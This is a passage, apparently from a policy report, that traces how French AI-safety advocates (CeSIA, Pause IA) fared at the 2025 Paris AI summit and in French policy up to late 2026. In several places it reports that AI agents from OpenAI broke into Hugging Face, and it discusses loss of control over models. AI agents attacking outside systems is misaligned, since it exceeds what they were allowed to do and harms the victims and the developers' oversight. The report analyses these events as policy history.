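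The Future Society, which took the risks of advanced AI seriously, helped collect opinions for the French government as one of the consultation's five organisers. The following September, it joined CeSIA in launching the call for red lines. The consultation drew several thousand contributions. Bouverot summarised them by saying that people did not want to be passive consumers of AI and wished to help design and govern it. Her summary did not mention catastrophe. The press kit does not link any decision to a particular contribution, so it cannot be used to measure what the advocates achieved through the consultation.

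The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter of 2023, employed someone to work on the summit. In November 2024, Bello (2024) addressed separate recommendations to the French hosts, China, the United States and the European AI Office in *Recommandations de FLI pour le Sommet pour l'Action sur l'IA*. She wrote in French and arranged her proposals for the programme under the organisers' own three headings, "science", "solutions" and "standards", fitting safety into the French framework rather than asking the hosts to replace it. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, told AFP that France should not miss the opportunity to act.

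Pause IA planned a more public event. Its *Presentation Document* proposed a one-day "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI" on 8 or 9 February, in a Paris auditorium that it had yet to confirm. The programme included talks, round tables, stands, scientific posters and a competition for young researchers, and Pause IA would present its draft treaty. It wanted decision-makers, journalists and students to attend and hoped for at least ten partner organisations, but named no partners or speakers. It is unclear whether the forum took place, so it cannot count as evidence of the movement's strength or influence.

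Even with a full auditorium, the event would have come late in the drafting of the summit's declaration. The Council of the European Union sent the text to member states' delegations on 7 February (*Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). It was already a revised version, and the Council described the latest change, to the title, as minor. Diplomats could still have altered the text, but the time to produce proposals for the summit, one of Pause IA's aims, had been the previous autumn.

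CeSIA sought a place in the official calendar instead. Its series of online round tables, the Turing Dialogues on AI Governance, became an official side event. In *Developing AI Evaluation Standards*, CeSIA announced the round table on common evaluation methods, which was to bring together Campos; Nicolas Miailhe, who now ran the testing company PRISM Eval; and Agnès Delaborde of the national testing laboratory LNE. Delaborde's participation was the most useful for CeSIA, because LNE became a member of INESIA when the government created the institute days before the summit.

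On 11 February CeSIA and Sorbonne University held a second official side event, on how AI safety institutes, which are public testing bodies, could help scientists agree on the main risks of advanced AI. Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* announced that the British institute would take part and that INESIA and the European AI Office planned to. CeSIA wrote of "mitigating risks and unlocking opportunities" in its invitation, *Registration*, and did not mention extinction.

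Arranging such a meeting at the Sorbonne was an achievement for a group with eight employees. But the official label was not very exclusive, since the foreign ministry expected more than 100 events alongside the summit that day. The officials CeSIA most needed to persuade also had good reasons to be elsewhere, because heads of state were meeting at the Grand Palais the same day and start-ups and investors were gathering at Station F.

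### Who spoke at the Grand Palais

Optimists dominated the main stage. According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, wanted Europe and the world to adopt AI faster. OpenAI executives said that government leaders had been more interested in private meetings in getting data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety.

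The organisers did admit some critics. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI Global Union, prepared a speech warning that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct the American research institute AI Now, were official delegates. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they objected that companies and governments were settling the important questions in private, outside the summit. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) chose 50 "AI for good" projects from 770 submissions and showed them at the Grand Palais.

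Safety researchers were also in Paris, but mostly in other buildings. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that participating organisations hastily arranged their own presentations on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city, and that the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. The organisers had promised in their press kit to "take stock" of the companies' voluntary safety commitments, but according to Campos and Touzet, the programme included no follow-up on the frameworks the companies had promised in Seoul.

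John McDermid, who directs a centre for the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, attended the week's events as a guest and speaker. In *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, McDermid (2025) found that safety "in all its forms", including privacy, was a theme across five days. His impression was different from Ó hÉigeartaigh's, but the two accounts are compatible, because safety in the broad sense was discussed all week, while people concerned about models escaping control had to know which hotel was hosting that discussion.

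The organisers admitted union leaders and rights groups, which suggests that they left out catastrophic risk because they considered it unproven, and not simply to keep out people who might spoil a celebration. Bengio's experience supports this explanation. He had a Turing Award, the backing of some 30 governments and a mandate from the earlier summits, but his findings still did not reach the main stage. CeSIA's youth and small size are therefore not enough to explain why its concerns fared badly.

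Bengio was at least able to argue his case on a panel elsewhere in the city before the leaders' meeting. A former Chinese ambassador to Britain told him that open-source AI, which anyone can download and inspect, made it easier to find and fix problems. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse it just as easily, but conceded that researchers could spot safety faults more readily in the Chinese assistant DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

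### The declaration, request by request

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada published the final text with a list of its signatories. The table compares what the advocates wanted with what the governments agreed to.

| Request | Who made it | Corresponding text in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty to pause the most advanced training | Pause IA | No treaty, pause or binding duty |
| Scientific consensus on the main risks of advanced AI | CeSIA | A renewed commitment to create a UN scientific panel; no mention of the International AI Safety Report |
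| A stronger role for AI safety institutes | CeSIA | No mention of them |
| Common international standards for evaluation | CeSIA | "Policy standards, in line with international frameworks"; no mention of testing |
| Follow-up on the companies' promises in Seoul | Campos and Touzet | "We note the voluntary commitments launched there" |
| Recognition that people could lose control of AI | CeSIA and Pause IA | No mention; the only risk it names is to the integrity of information |

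In the passage on earlier summits, the governments "commend" the role of Bletchley Park and Seoul but only "note" the companies' commitments. In diplomatic language, noting something means acknowledging it without approving it or asking for more. None of the signatories undertook to check whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments.

Olson, in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, thought the 799-word statement did almost nothing to make AI safer. Its paragraph on trust and safety has 69 words, and the word "risks" appears only once in the statement. The signatories gave much more space to closing the digital divide, saving energy and observing the effects of AI on jobs, for which they supported a network of observatories. A similar network of testing bodies already existed, and CeSIA had devoted its event at the Sorbonne to it.

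The UN panel is the most plausible success for CeSIA, because a permanent scientific panel could do some of what it wanted. The declaration commits its signatories to this Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But the UN General Assembly had already promised both in its Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the governments in Paris would probably have reaffirmed that promise without CeSIA.

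American pressure may also have shaped the text. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. The final declaration repeatedly mentions the environment and the United Nations but never mentions existential risk. If the report was correct, the hosts kept the two subjects that mattered to them and left out the one their envoy associated with science fiction. They may not have needed persuading to leave it out, since the draft that had leaked by the first morning alluded only cursorily to the aims of Bletchley Park.

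### The American and British refusals

Fifty-eight states signed the declaration, including China and India, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, and according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, so did several other countries that had taken part in the Bletchley process. He considers the United States and the United Kingdom the strongest countries in the technical testing of advanced models, and most of the leading companies that want to build human-level AI are based in one or the other.

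The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Many observers thought the American government also disliked the declaration's language on diversity and inclusion. Britain complained that the text gave too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Campos and Touzet saw this as a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley Park. They may have been right, but the British government also wanted good relations with Donald Trump, which gave it another reason to side with the United States.

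The refusals therefore gave the French advocates little they could use. The American objection was the opposite of theirs. The British objection was closer, but it came from a government that had already come to take frontier risks seriously under its own prime minister, independently of France.

### "The summit missed this opportunity"

Bengio wrote on X that science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for "greater focus and urgency". He wanted the next summit to concentrate on the need for democracies to keep their lead, which he mentioned first, and on the risks of AI and the coming economic changes. Keeping that lead could justify going faster, so his statement supports the advocates' view of the danger more than their view of what to do about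 it.

The two commentaries that RUSI published are severely critical of the summit, and both carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. For the French debate, who wrote them matters more than who published them. Campos, who with Touzet calls the summit "a setback for global AI risk management", advises CeSIA, which was on the losing side at the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes as a member of the AI safety community, and admits that he and many colleagues underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. They had expected the hosts to respect the process that began at Bletchley Park, even if the emphasis shifted.

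Campos and Touzet disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh about what to do next. They suggested that future summits could have two tracks, one on frontier risks and the other on the benefits of AI for a larger group of countries. If that failed, they wanted a new forum, and pointed to the Geneva conference of 1955. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War exchanged knowledge about civilian nuclear power there, which made later talks on safety easier. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to try to return the next summit, in India, to the goals of Bletchley Park. He feared that mixing extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would produce weak results on all three, and preferred small, technical negotiations on security.

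Other observers welcomed the change. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argued that policymakers had adopted the flexible term "AI safety" to discuss real problems, such as cybersecurity and disinformation, while soothing people who feared extinction. On this view, they could now drop the term without losing anything. But the summit neglected the companies' safety frameworks, which mostly deal with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers that people can worry about without believing in superintelligence. eTrade for all called the summit a success because it had moved the debate from long-term risks towards innovation and the public good.

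In their defence, the organisers noted in the press kit that only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. A meeting about the most advanced models favours the few countries that build them. France gave many others a reason to come by adding energy, languages, health and access to data to the agenda, and Bouverot wrote that she had invited people from more than a hundred countries. Rwanda, Senegal, Cambodia and Djibouti signed the declaration. A catastrophe would affect them as much as anyone, so their presence would matter to any future agreement on safety.

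This is a good argument for adding subjects, but it does not explain why the organisers removed one. A session on the International AI Safety Report would not have stopped Senegal from attending, and countries without testing laboratories had more to learn from it than Britain or the United States. The programme lasted six days and had five tracks, so lack of time is not a convincing explanation either. The invitations to so many countries show that the organisers wanted to include them, but the treatment of the report reflects the organisers' judgement that its most serious risks were remote.

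Rights groups judged the summit harshly, for different reasons. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* criticised an uncritical embrace of the technology, a flurry of investment announcements and a turn towards deregulation. Müller and Spielkamp, the directors of AlgorithmWatch, were more positive about one result. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they thought that the environmental impact of AI had entered international politics for good. Campaigners worried about energy had won a place in the summit's declaration, while those worried about catastrophe had lost theirs. The hosts already cared about energy, partly because France has plenty of nuclear electricity to offer data centres, which Macron himself promoted with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug".

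In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford predicted the mood would change again. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a major security incident might change it, and seventeen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026, France took the subject it had kept off the Paris programme to the UN Security Council.

### Hiatus and the other opposition to the summit

Hiatus, the largest French coalition against the summit, said almost nothing about catastrophic risk. It brought together trade unions, environmental groups and defenders of civil liberties. Ensemble's *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde* reports that the founders timed its launch for the run-up to the summit, to denounce the way public policy served the interests of technology companies and the harm AI does to people and the environment. They promised joint actions over the following months.

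The first 22 signatories of Hiatus' founding manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, included the president of the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the country's best-known human rights association, and representatives of the union federation Solidaires, the teachers' union SNES-FSU, the anti-globalisation group Attac and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. Neither CeSIA nor Pause IA was among them. The signatories blamed AI for exploiting workers in poor countries, taking skills away from farmers and artists, worsening discrimination, consuming water and energy, and helping governments cut public services. They demanded democratic control of the technology and a drastic limit on its uses.

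A separate counter-summit involving the journalists' union SNJ was due to take place at the Théâtre de la Concorde on the afternoon of 10 February. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025) announced that about twenty speakers, including teachers, translators, dubbing artists and makers of animated films, would describe how AI was already affecting their work. Anne Hidalgo, then mayor of Paris, and the actor Vincent Elbaz were also due to attend.

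Hiatus and Pause IA both opposed the AI race, wanted democratic control, and thought France should not build its policy on catching up with the United States and China. The manifesto said Europe had probably already lost that race. Pause IA could have used this argument to answer people who said a moratorium would hurt France most. Pause IA's demand for a ban on training with copyrighted material would have pleased the translators and actors at the Théâtre de la Concorde.

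But the two groups wanted to restrict different things. Pause IA wanted to ban the training of models more capable than those of 2023. Employers could still have used existing systems to monitor staff, and government offices could still have used algorithms to decide who receives benefits. Hiatus wanted to limit those uses, but even if France had adopted all of its demands, OpenAI could still have trained a more dangerous model in California.

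CeSIA was even further from Hiatus. The manifesto rejected the idea that AI is bound to bring progress as long as people take "certain risks" into account, and CeSIA's invitation to the Sorbonne, with its promise of reducing risks and unlocking opportunities, came very close to that idea. They also disagreed about the AI Act. CeSIA was helping to write the code that would put the law into practice, while Hiatus regarded the law as a means of promoting a growing market. CeSIA also wanted civil servants and AI companies to attend its events, which would have been awkward for a member of a coalition that accused civil servants of serving those companies.

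Joining forces would also have created difficulties for both sides. The unions and rights groups had members who faced AI at work, and many on the left believed that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. These groups would have had to explain why they were sharing a platform with organisations close to Silicon Valley philanthropy. CeSIA was trying to look like a neutral technical adviser, and joining a campaign against capitalism and austerity would have made that harder.

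There is no evidence that Hiatus worked with either organisation on the summit. Pause IA later moved towards the coalition's subjects with a campaign on AI and employment, which collected testimonies much as the counter-summit had planned to do. Jobs were a more promising basis for cooperation than the summit had been, because people who fear losing their jobs and people who fear extinction can both want companies to slow down, even if they would disagree about when to stop.

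## French government and parliamentary policy from 2023 to 2026

The Paris summit organisers' attitude to catastrophic risk predated the summit. The government's Artificial Intelligence Commission, which Anne Bouverot had co-chaired, had already advised the president on how seriously to take the danger. French policy became more cautious in 2026, but more out of concern about hackers and dependence on American technology than about machines escaping human control.

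### The commission's report and Pause IA's reply

Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, announced the commission in September 2023. Its purpose was to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from the French research-data centre CASD. That purpose made it likely to advise on how to build AI quickly rather than on whether to slow down. Bouverot told parliament, in a hearing transcribed by the Assemblée nationale, that the commission had 15 expert members, assisted by 15 rapporteurs, and heard more than 600 people. The members, who helped write its advice, included Yann LeCun, the best-known French sceptic about catastrophic AI risk, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, the French company with most to lose from strict rules.

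The Commission de l'intelligence artificielle gave President Macron its 25 proposals on 13 March 2024. It told him that current systems would not end humanity and that a future existential threat was hypothetical, but that France should still acquire the means to test the most advanced models. In a separate chapter, after others on harm to the planet and a possible financial bubble, it asked whether France should prepare for an AI "smarter than us".

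Pause IA replied with a point-by-point counter-assessment of the report, backed by 14 experts and five organisations. The commission had only slightly more experts, but it also had a mandate and had held hundreds of hearings. The main disagreements also appear in Pause IA's published demands and in its founder Maxime Fournes's comments to the press about the report.

Fournes could have accepted the commission's sentence about current systems, since he was mainly worried about later ones. His complaint that the commission ignored how fast agents were improving gained support two years later, when hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. His answer to the word "hypothetical" is weaker, because the estimates of extinction risk that Pause IA cites are only opinions.

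The sharpest disagreement was about investment. The commission thought France would decline without heavy investment, while Fournes thought the investment itself was dangerous. The answer depends partly on what other countries do, so better knowledge of the technology alone would not settle it. If the United States and China carried on, French restraint would harm France a great deal and make the world only slightly safer, but if they agreed to stop, the commission would have much less reason to fear falling behind.

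The commission and Pause IA both wanted tests. The commission wanted France to be able to measure how dangerous a model was, though a laboratory that can only measure has no power to stop a developer. Pause IA wants developers to need permission before they train a model.

Pause IA replied after the commission had finished its work, so the counter-assessment could influence only the people who later acted on the report. No government decision is known to have followed from the counter-assessment.

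### How parliament treated existential risk

*ChatGPT, et après ?*, the November 2024 report of parliament's science office, devotes about eleven of its several hundred pages to existential risk (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024). The section, whose heading runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "scénarios à la Terminator", is in a chapter on worrying political problems, alongside lost sovereignty, disinformation and cyberattacks.

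They argue that AGI is possible but not certain, and that this makes existential risk even less probable. This follows if only AGI could cause extinction, since an outcome cannot be more probable than something it requires. But the risk could still be large. If AGI has an even chance of arriving and would then have a one in ten chance of causing extinction, the combined probability is 5 per cent. The argument also does not apply to a group that uses an ordinary model to help it make a virus, because that catastrophe would not require AGI.

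Sabatou and colleagues sort opinion into three camps. "Techno-pessimists" see an existential risk that calls for either a moratorium or transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human beings. "Moderate pessimists" see a threat that preventive measures can deal with. "Techno-optimists" see no threat and want development to continue calmly under pragmatic rules. Pause IA clearly belongs in the first camp and CeSIA in the second. The scheme fits CeSIA better than the commission's question about whether to be afraid, because it has a place for people who take the danger seriously without demanding a halt. It fits Pause IA less well, since a movement that wants ordinary people to control AI has little in common with transhumanists. The techno-pessimists got about five pages, and each of the other camps got a page or less.

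The three parliamentarians heard both sides. At a later hearing, which OPECST published as *Où va l'IA ?* (2026), Alexandre Sabatou recalled that LeCun had expected progress to slow, as when someone digging hits a layer of granite. Yoshua Bengio had told them that AGI might come very soon. Their selection was fairer than that of the commission, which included LeCun but not Bengio. However, one of the report's headings refers to the probability of "plateaus", which is closer to LeCun's forecast.

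According to their summary of the report, Sabatou and colleagues compared the French AI strategy with those of 17 other countries and examined about ten projects for governing AI worldwide. They intended five of their 18 recommendations for the Paris summit, whose programme they were trying to influence as members of parliament outside the organising team.

### CeSIA before the science office

The office returned to the subject on 2 April 2026. Sabatou said that most performance tests showed exponential progress and asked whether that progress would reach a ceiling. Patrick Pérez, director of the French research laboratory Kyutai, replied that in some fields language models had gone from primary-school to university level within a year. Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who in 2024 had asked for less science fiction, said that some developments were arriving faster than the office had imagined.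 He listed fears about jobs, the environment and copyright.

CeSIA sent Arthur Grimonpont, its head of advocacy, who had previously worked on AI at Reporters Without Borders. He spoke after representatives of company associations in a discussion of how businesses adopt AI. He began with social media, whose recommendation algorithms choose what five billion people see for two and a half hours a day. He argued that these simple systems had already damaged public debate because their designers gave them the wrong objective. The example was a good way to explain alignment to politicians, since it used a harm they already knew and did not require them to imagine a superintelligence.

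Grimonpont then presented the four systemic risks recognised under the AI Act. He began with the manipulation of information, followed by biological and chemical weapons and then cyberattacks. He ended with the worrying abilities and tendencies of the most advanced models, the risk that French sceptics mocked most often.

He claimed that, according to biosecurity experts, AI had already multiplied the probability of an artificial pandemic by five. This increase is hard to interpret without knowing the original probability. A risk of one in a thousand per year would now be one in 200, which would justify a large public effort, but a risk of one in a million would still be only one in 200,000. The figure is also based on expert judgement, not a count of attempted attacks.

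Speakers from outside CeSIA made some of the same points. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, a senior scientist at Inria, the national computer science institute, told members that AI agents raised questions about cybersecurity, regulation and "la perte de contrôle" (loss of control). Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at Sorbonne University who sits on the office's scientific council, asked whether human control would always be possible. He called work on safety and security very important, though he also said that "reasoning" models create only a kind of illusion of reasoning.

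CeSIA's contribution is easier to identify here than almost anywhere else in French policy, because the transcript records what Grimonpont told the parliamentarians. But the hearing was for information, and the office was not considering a bill. Given Gerbeau's remark, members would probably also have heard something about loss of control without CeSIA.

### INESIA, an institute made of other institutes

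Just before the Paris summit, the government announced INESIA, which brings together four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the testing laboratory LNE, Inria and PEReN. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) notes that the government did not create a new legal structure for it. INESIA therefore cannot hire staff, sign contracts or buy computers in its own name, and depends on what its members choose to lend it.

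INESIA does not need to be a separate legal body to be strong. The British AI security institute is part of a ministry, but it has a large staff and budget of its own. INESIA's difficulty is more that four organisations with other duties have to agree on its work.

According to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026), two parts of the state supervise it: the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises, which promotes French industry, and the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. The directorate would naturally worry about burdens on companies, and the secretariat about foreign states and hackers. Neither is clearly responsible for a risk such as a model escaping its developer's control.

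About a year after its creation, INESIA published a programme of eleven projects for 2026 and 2027. Four support regulation, for instance by supplying tools to the at least 16 French authorities that will enforce the AI Act, and by building an open library to assess detectors of AI-generated text, images and sound. In another project, ANSSI catalogues known attacks on AI products and develops penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

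Three projects concern systemic risk:

- establishing objective evidence about systemic risks;
- evaluating systems of AI agents;
- securing France's place in the international network of AI safety institutes.

The project on objective evidence comes closest to what CeSIA wanted. LeMagIT explains that for the gravest dangers, such as offensive hacking and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, outsiders generally have to rely on what AI companies say about their own models. INESIA's members want to reduce this reliance, and plan to identify the most useful research, assess ways of reducing the risks and assemble test data. They plan to do the same for agents, a sensible choice given that agents broke into Hugging Face some months later.

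The programme gives no public dates for its most important results, and LeMagIT's description of it mentions no right to examine a model before release and no power to delay a release. If INESIA gave a ministry an alarming evaluation, the ministry might therefore still need another body, probably the European Commission's AI Office, to act on it.

In January 2024, the Institut Montaigne, an established Paris think tank close to business, published *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*. The paper proposed an evaluation centre that would bring together existing organisations that year, followed by a permanent authority created by law. It would assess the performance and risks of the most advanced systems and help companies manage those risks. The think tank had made similar recommendations in April 2023, and it complained that France was now late because Britain, the United States and Singapore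 had all announced institutes by the end of 2023.

INESIA closely resembles the proposed centre, although it was created a year later than the think tank wanted. France has not created the proposed authority. The Institut Montaigne described evaluation as a minimum safety net where strict rules are lacking, one that lets the state intervene if it judges a risk unacceptable. INESIA can carry out the evaluation, but intervening would require an authority with legal powers.

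CeSIA wanted independent tests with legal force, and Pause IA wants an international agency whose approval developers would need before training. INESIA partly meets CeSIA's demand but does very little to meet Pause IA's.

CeSIA's advice to the government may have helped bring about INESIA, but other causes are at least as plausible. The commission had recommended a capacity to test models, and France had signed the Seoul Declaration on safe AI in May 2024. Campus France presents INESIA as a consequence of that declaration and as France's entry into a network with the United States, Japan, Kenya and others. France was also about to host the next summit, and having no institute of its own would have been embarrassing. The Institut Montaigne made its proposal two months before CeSIA began work, though the proposal's author, Milo Rignell, now sits on CeSIA's board.

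### What Mistral AI has to lose

French officials thinking of restricting advanced models have to weigh the effect on Mistral AI, which Politico, cited by Clubic, considers Europe's most serious candidate in the market for the most advanced models. A pause or costly compulsory tests would probably hurt Mistral more than its American rivals. The company is also central to the government's hope of depending less on American suppliers.

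In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development in 2023, ranked nine AI companies by how well they manage risk. Mistral, assessed for the first time, came last, behind the Chinese companies Z.ai (fifth), Alibaba (sixth) and DeepSeek (eighth). Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and xAI came seventh, AFP reported. Seven researchers and governance specialists assessed the companies in six categories, using public information and material the companies supplied.

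Mistral objected that the method suited closed models. It publishes many "open-weight" models, which customers can download and modify, and it told AFP that those customers decide how to adjust a model and can build the safety controls they need. This fairly describes customers such as banks and hospitals, but a criminal who downloads the same model can leave the controls out, and Mistral cannot take the model back. The objection also does not explain the ranking, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish many open-weight models too and all ranked above Mistral.

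The institute's president, Max Tegmark, gave a simpler reason, saying that his staff had contacted Mistral many times and that, unlike most of the companies, it had not answered the questionnaire. Some of Mistral's low score may therefore reflect missing answers rather than bad practice, but outsiders cannot judge whether a company is careful without the information that Mistral declined to give. Mistral also replied that it complies with the AI Act, which sets a lower standard than the voluntary measures that the ranking rewards.

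The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its ranking is not neutral. CeSIA's experiments give more specific reasons for concern, because Mistral Large often answered requests that it had labelled harmful.

In September 2026 Mistral rejected a pause and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. Those two companies held the top two places in the ranking and Mistral came last, which makes the accusation look more convenient for Mistral but does not make it false.

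Ministers continued to focus mainly on expanding AI in France. On 11 August, three weeks after OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu reviewed his government's record on AI (Başhoruz, 2026, *Lecornu dresse le bilan d’un an d’action en faveur de l’intelligence artificielle*). He cited €655 million of additional investment and a chatbot for public employees, and promised a health assistant on the national insurance website. He compared AI with the atom to explain why France had to go faster, whereas Pause IA uses the same comparison to argue for international inspectors.

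### The G7 at Évian

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the group's summit at Évian in June. Pause IA was at first very disappointed by the official statements on AI safety. It changed its tone after 17 June, when representatives of the member states met the heads of American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

ChannelNews, citing Politico, reported Macron's announcement that the G7 countries would spend the following months building a platform for "quelques démocraties" (a few democracies) to discuss the risks of AI and define common standards. Pause IA took this as recognition that the most advanced systems pose major security risks that states must address together. It asked France to use the rest of its G7 presidency to put this cooperation into practice, and repeated its demand for a pause in AI training.

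The announcement stated an intention to talk, with no standards yet and no obligations for companies. It also left out China. A few democracies could agree on how to test models or share warnings about attacks, but Pause IA's moratorium would require China's consent. Standards written only by democracies might make that consent harder to obtain if Chinese leaders saw them as a way to keep China behind.

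The most discussed model was Anthropic's Mythos, which Pause IA mentioned by name. In early April Anthropic had decided to limit access to a handful of organisations, so that they could fix thousands of software flaws before attackers found them. In early June the American government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using the model, and the company took it offline. AFP reported that the government lifted the ban at the end of the month, so it was still in force when the leaders met at Évian.

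Mythos therefore showed French officials that an AI model could find weaknesses in the computers hospitals and banks depend on, and that an American decision could cut France off from the tool needed to fix those weaknesses. Neither problem involves a model acting against its developers. Greater caution is a natural response to the first, and a faster French programme to the second.

Two days after the Évian meeting with the companies, the government declared military AI an "essential security interest", according to *France designates military AI as 'essential security interest'* (Erkul Dayanç, 2026). The decision lets the defence ministry use exceptional procurement rules and, where necessary, buy in weeks what had taken months. For AI built into systems able to use force, it also brings stricter security requirements and state oversight throughout the system's life. The ministry wanted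 control over its suppliers and technology, which is a different aim from the advocates' goal of preventing humans from losing control of AI.

### The Security Council and the defence council

The most prominent discussion of loss of control under French leadership took place at the United Nations Security Council. On 23 September 2026, while France held the monthly presidency, the Council's fifteen members heard the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Clubic reports that Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, warned of abilities in the most advanced models "qui n'avaient pas été anticipées" (that had not been anticipated). France chose the subject, although alphabetical rotation among the members determined the month of its presidency.

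Barrot's phrase is close to the advocates' premise that developers cannot fully predict what they are building, but he could have used it without accepting their conclusions. An official worried only about hacking could have said the same about Mythos. The meeting gave the companies a platform and brought the danger before the world's main security body. Clubic mentions no resolution or other decision.

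Three weeks later Macron devoted a meeting of his defence council to AI. The council is a small group of ministers and military leaders with whom the president settles matters such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence. AI is not on the legal list of its subjects, but his office justified the meeting by calling AI a strategic field, like space and nuclear energy, that raised major issues of "sécurité nationale et de souveraineté" (national security and sovereignty). *Macron to convene Defense and National Security Council meeting on AI* (2026), a summary of French coverage by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, adds that the meeting aimed to establish security frameworks and anticipate future challenges.

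The participants on 14 October were due to examine the risks for public services and companies and then set French priorities at home and in Europe. They included Lecornu, armed forces minister Catherine Vautrin and the chief of the defence staff. The council meets in private, and Clubic's report the next day gave the agenda but no decisions. The SGDSN prepares these meetings and helps to supervise INESIA, so evaluations of systemic risk could have reached the president through it, but it is unknown whether any did.

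The public part of the agenda was about cybersecurity. On the night of 11 to 12 October, hackers had taken over refrigerators in hundreds of supermarkets and pushed their temperature up to 50 °C. Officials said they had planned the meeting long before the attack and that the two were unconnected. The hackers had needed only flaws that specialists had documented in August, so better maintenance might have stopped them whether or not they used AI.

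The government could not impose such maintenance by presidential decision. Its Résilience bill, which would put a European cybersecurity directive into French law, was almost two years late. The bill would require about 15,000 organisations in 18 sectors, up from six, to meet security requirements and report incidents within 24 hours. The most critical organisations could be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide revenue. In July the European Commission took France to court over the delay. In October the leaders of the Assemblée nationale removed the bill from the agenda the day before its debate. In committee, members had extended the bill to software publishers, which might include companies that develop AI tools.

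The bill would mainly protect French organisations from attackers if parliament passed it. It would reduce the damage an escaped agent could do to a supermarket, since a well-maintained network is harder for anyone to enter, but it would not affect how a laboratory in California trains or contains that agent. An official could therefore support everything on the defence council's public agenda and still agree with the commission that extinction was hypothetical.

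### What caused the change

French leaders discussed the dangers of AI much more in 2026 than they had at the Paris summit. At least five causes are plausible, though some came too late to explain certain decisions.

| Possible cause | When it began or became prominent | French steps that came earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Allied governments' safety policies | November 2023 | The commission's creation |
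| CeSIA and Pause IA | 2023 and 2024 | The commission's creation |
| Mythos | April 2026 | INESIA, its programme and the invitation to CeSIA |
| Break-ins by AI agents | July 2026 | All of the above and Évian |
| The laboratories' latest warnings | September 2026 | All of the above |

The influence of allied governments best explains why France created INESIA. Britain created the first AI safety institute, others copied it, and France had signed the declaration that encouraged cooperation between them. Allied influence also discouraged strict rules, since American hostility to international regulation gave French ministers a reason to avoid them.

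The AI model Mythos is the strongest explanation for what happened at Évian. It appeared two months earlier, governments could see its effects, and the American ban made it a diplomatic problem. Tegmark told AFP that the model had alerted governments around the world to the power of AI in cyberattacks. His view deserves some weight because he has campaigned on AI risk for years and might have been expected to credit campaigners instead.

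The agents' break-ins best explain the Security Council session, where the head of the company they attacked spoke. The laboratories' warnings probably helped too. According to Clubic, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave those warnings as her reason for supporting a slowdown and did not name the campaigners. She said that if the people developing the technology were clear about the issue, "we should be too". She does not speak for France, but her statement is unusually direct evidence of the warnings' influence, because politicians seldom say who changed their minds.

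None of these events explains the parliamentary hearing of 2 April, since the office must have invited CeSIA before Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. By then CeSIA had run the red-lines campaign, taught at well-known schools and obtained work from the European Commission. These efforts are the most likely reason the office invited it rather than another organisation. This is the strongest evidence that French advocacy had a direct effect, though it led to a hearing and not a policy.

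Pause IA has the most difficulty showing an effect. It had prepared a campaign for the G7, and Macron then announced cooperation on AI risk, but at a meeting with the heads of the companies, two months after Mythos. The cooperation he announced was also far weaker than what Pause IA had demanded. The Évian announcement could easily have been the same without the campaign.

The causes may also have worked together. Fournes's theory is that an organisation can turn the alarm after a shock into political pressure. If so, Mythos and the break-ins would explain when officials became worried, while CeSIA might explain what they thought the danger was. The evidence from 2026 only partly fits this theory. Officials did respond to shocks, but they mostly described the danger in terms of national security and sovereignty, terms they had used before CeSIA existed.

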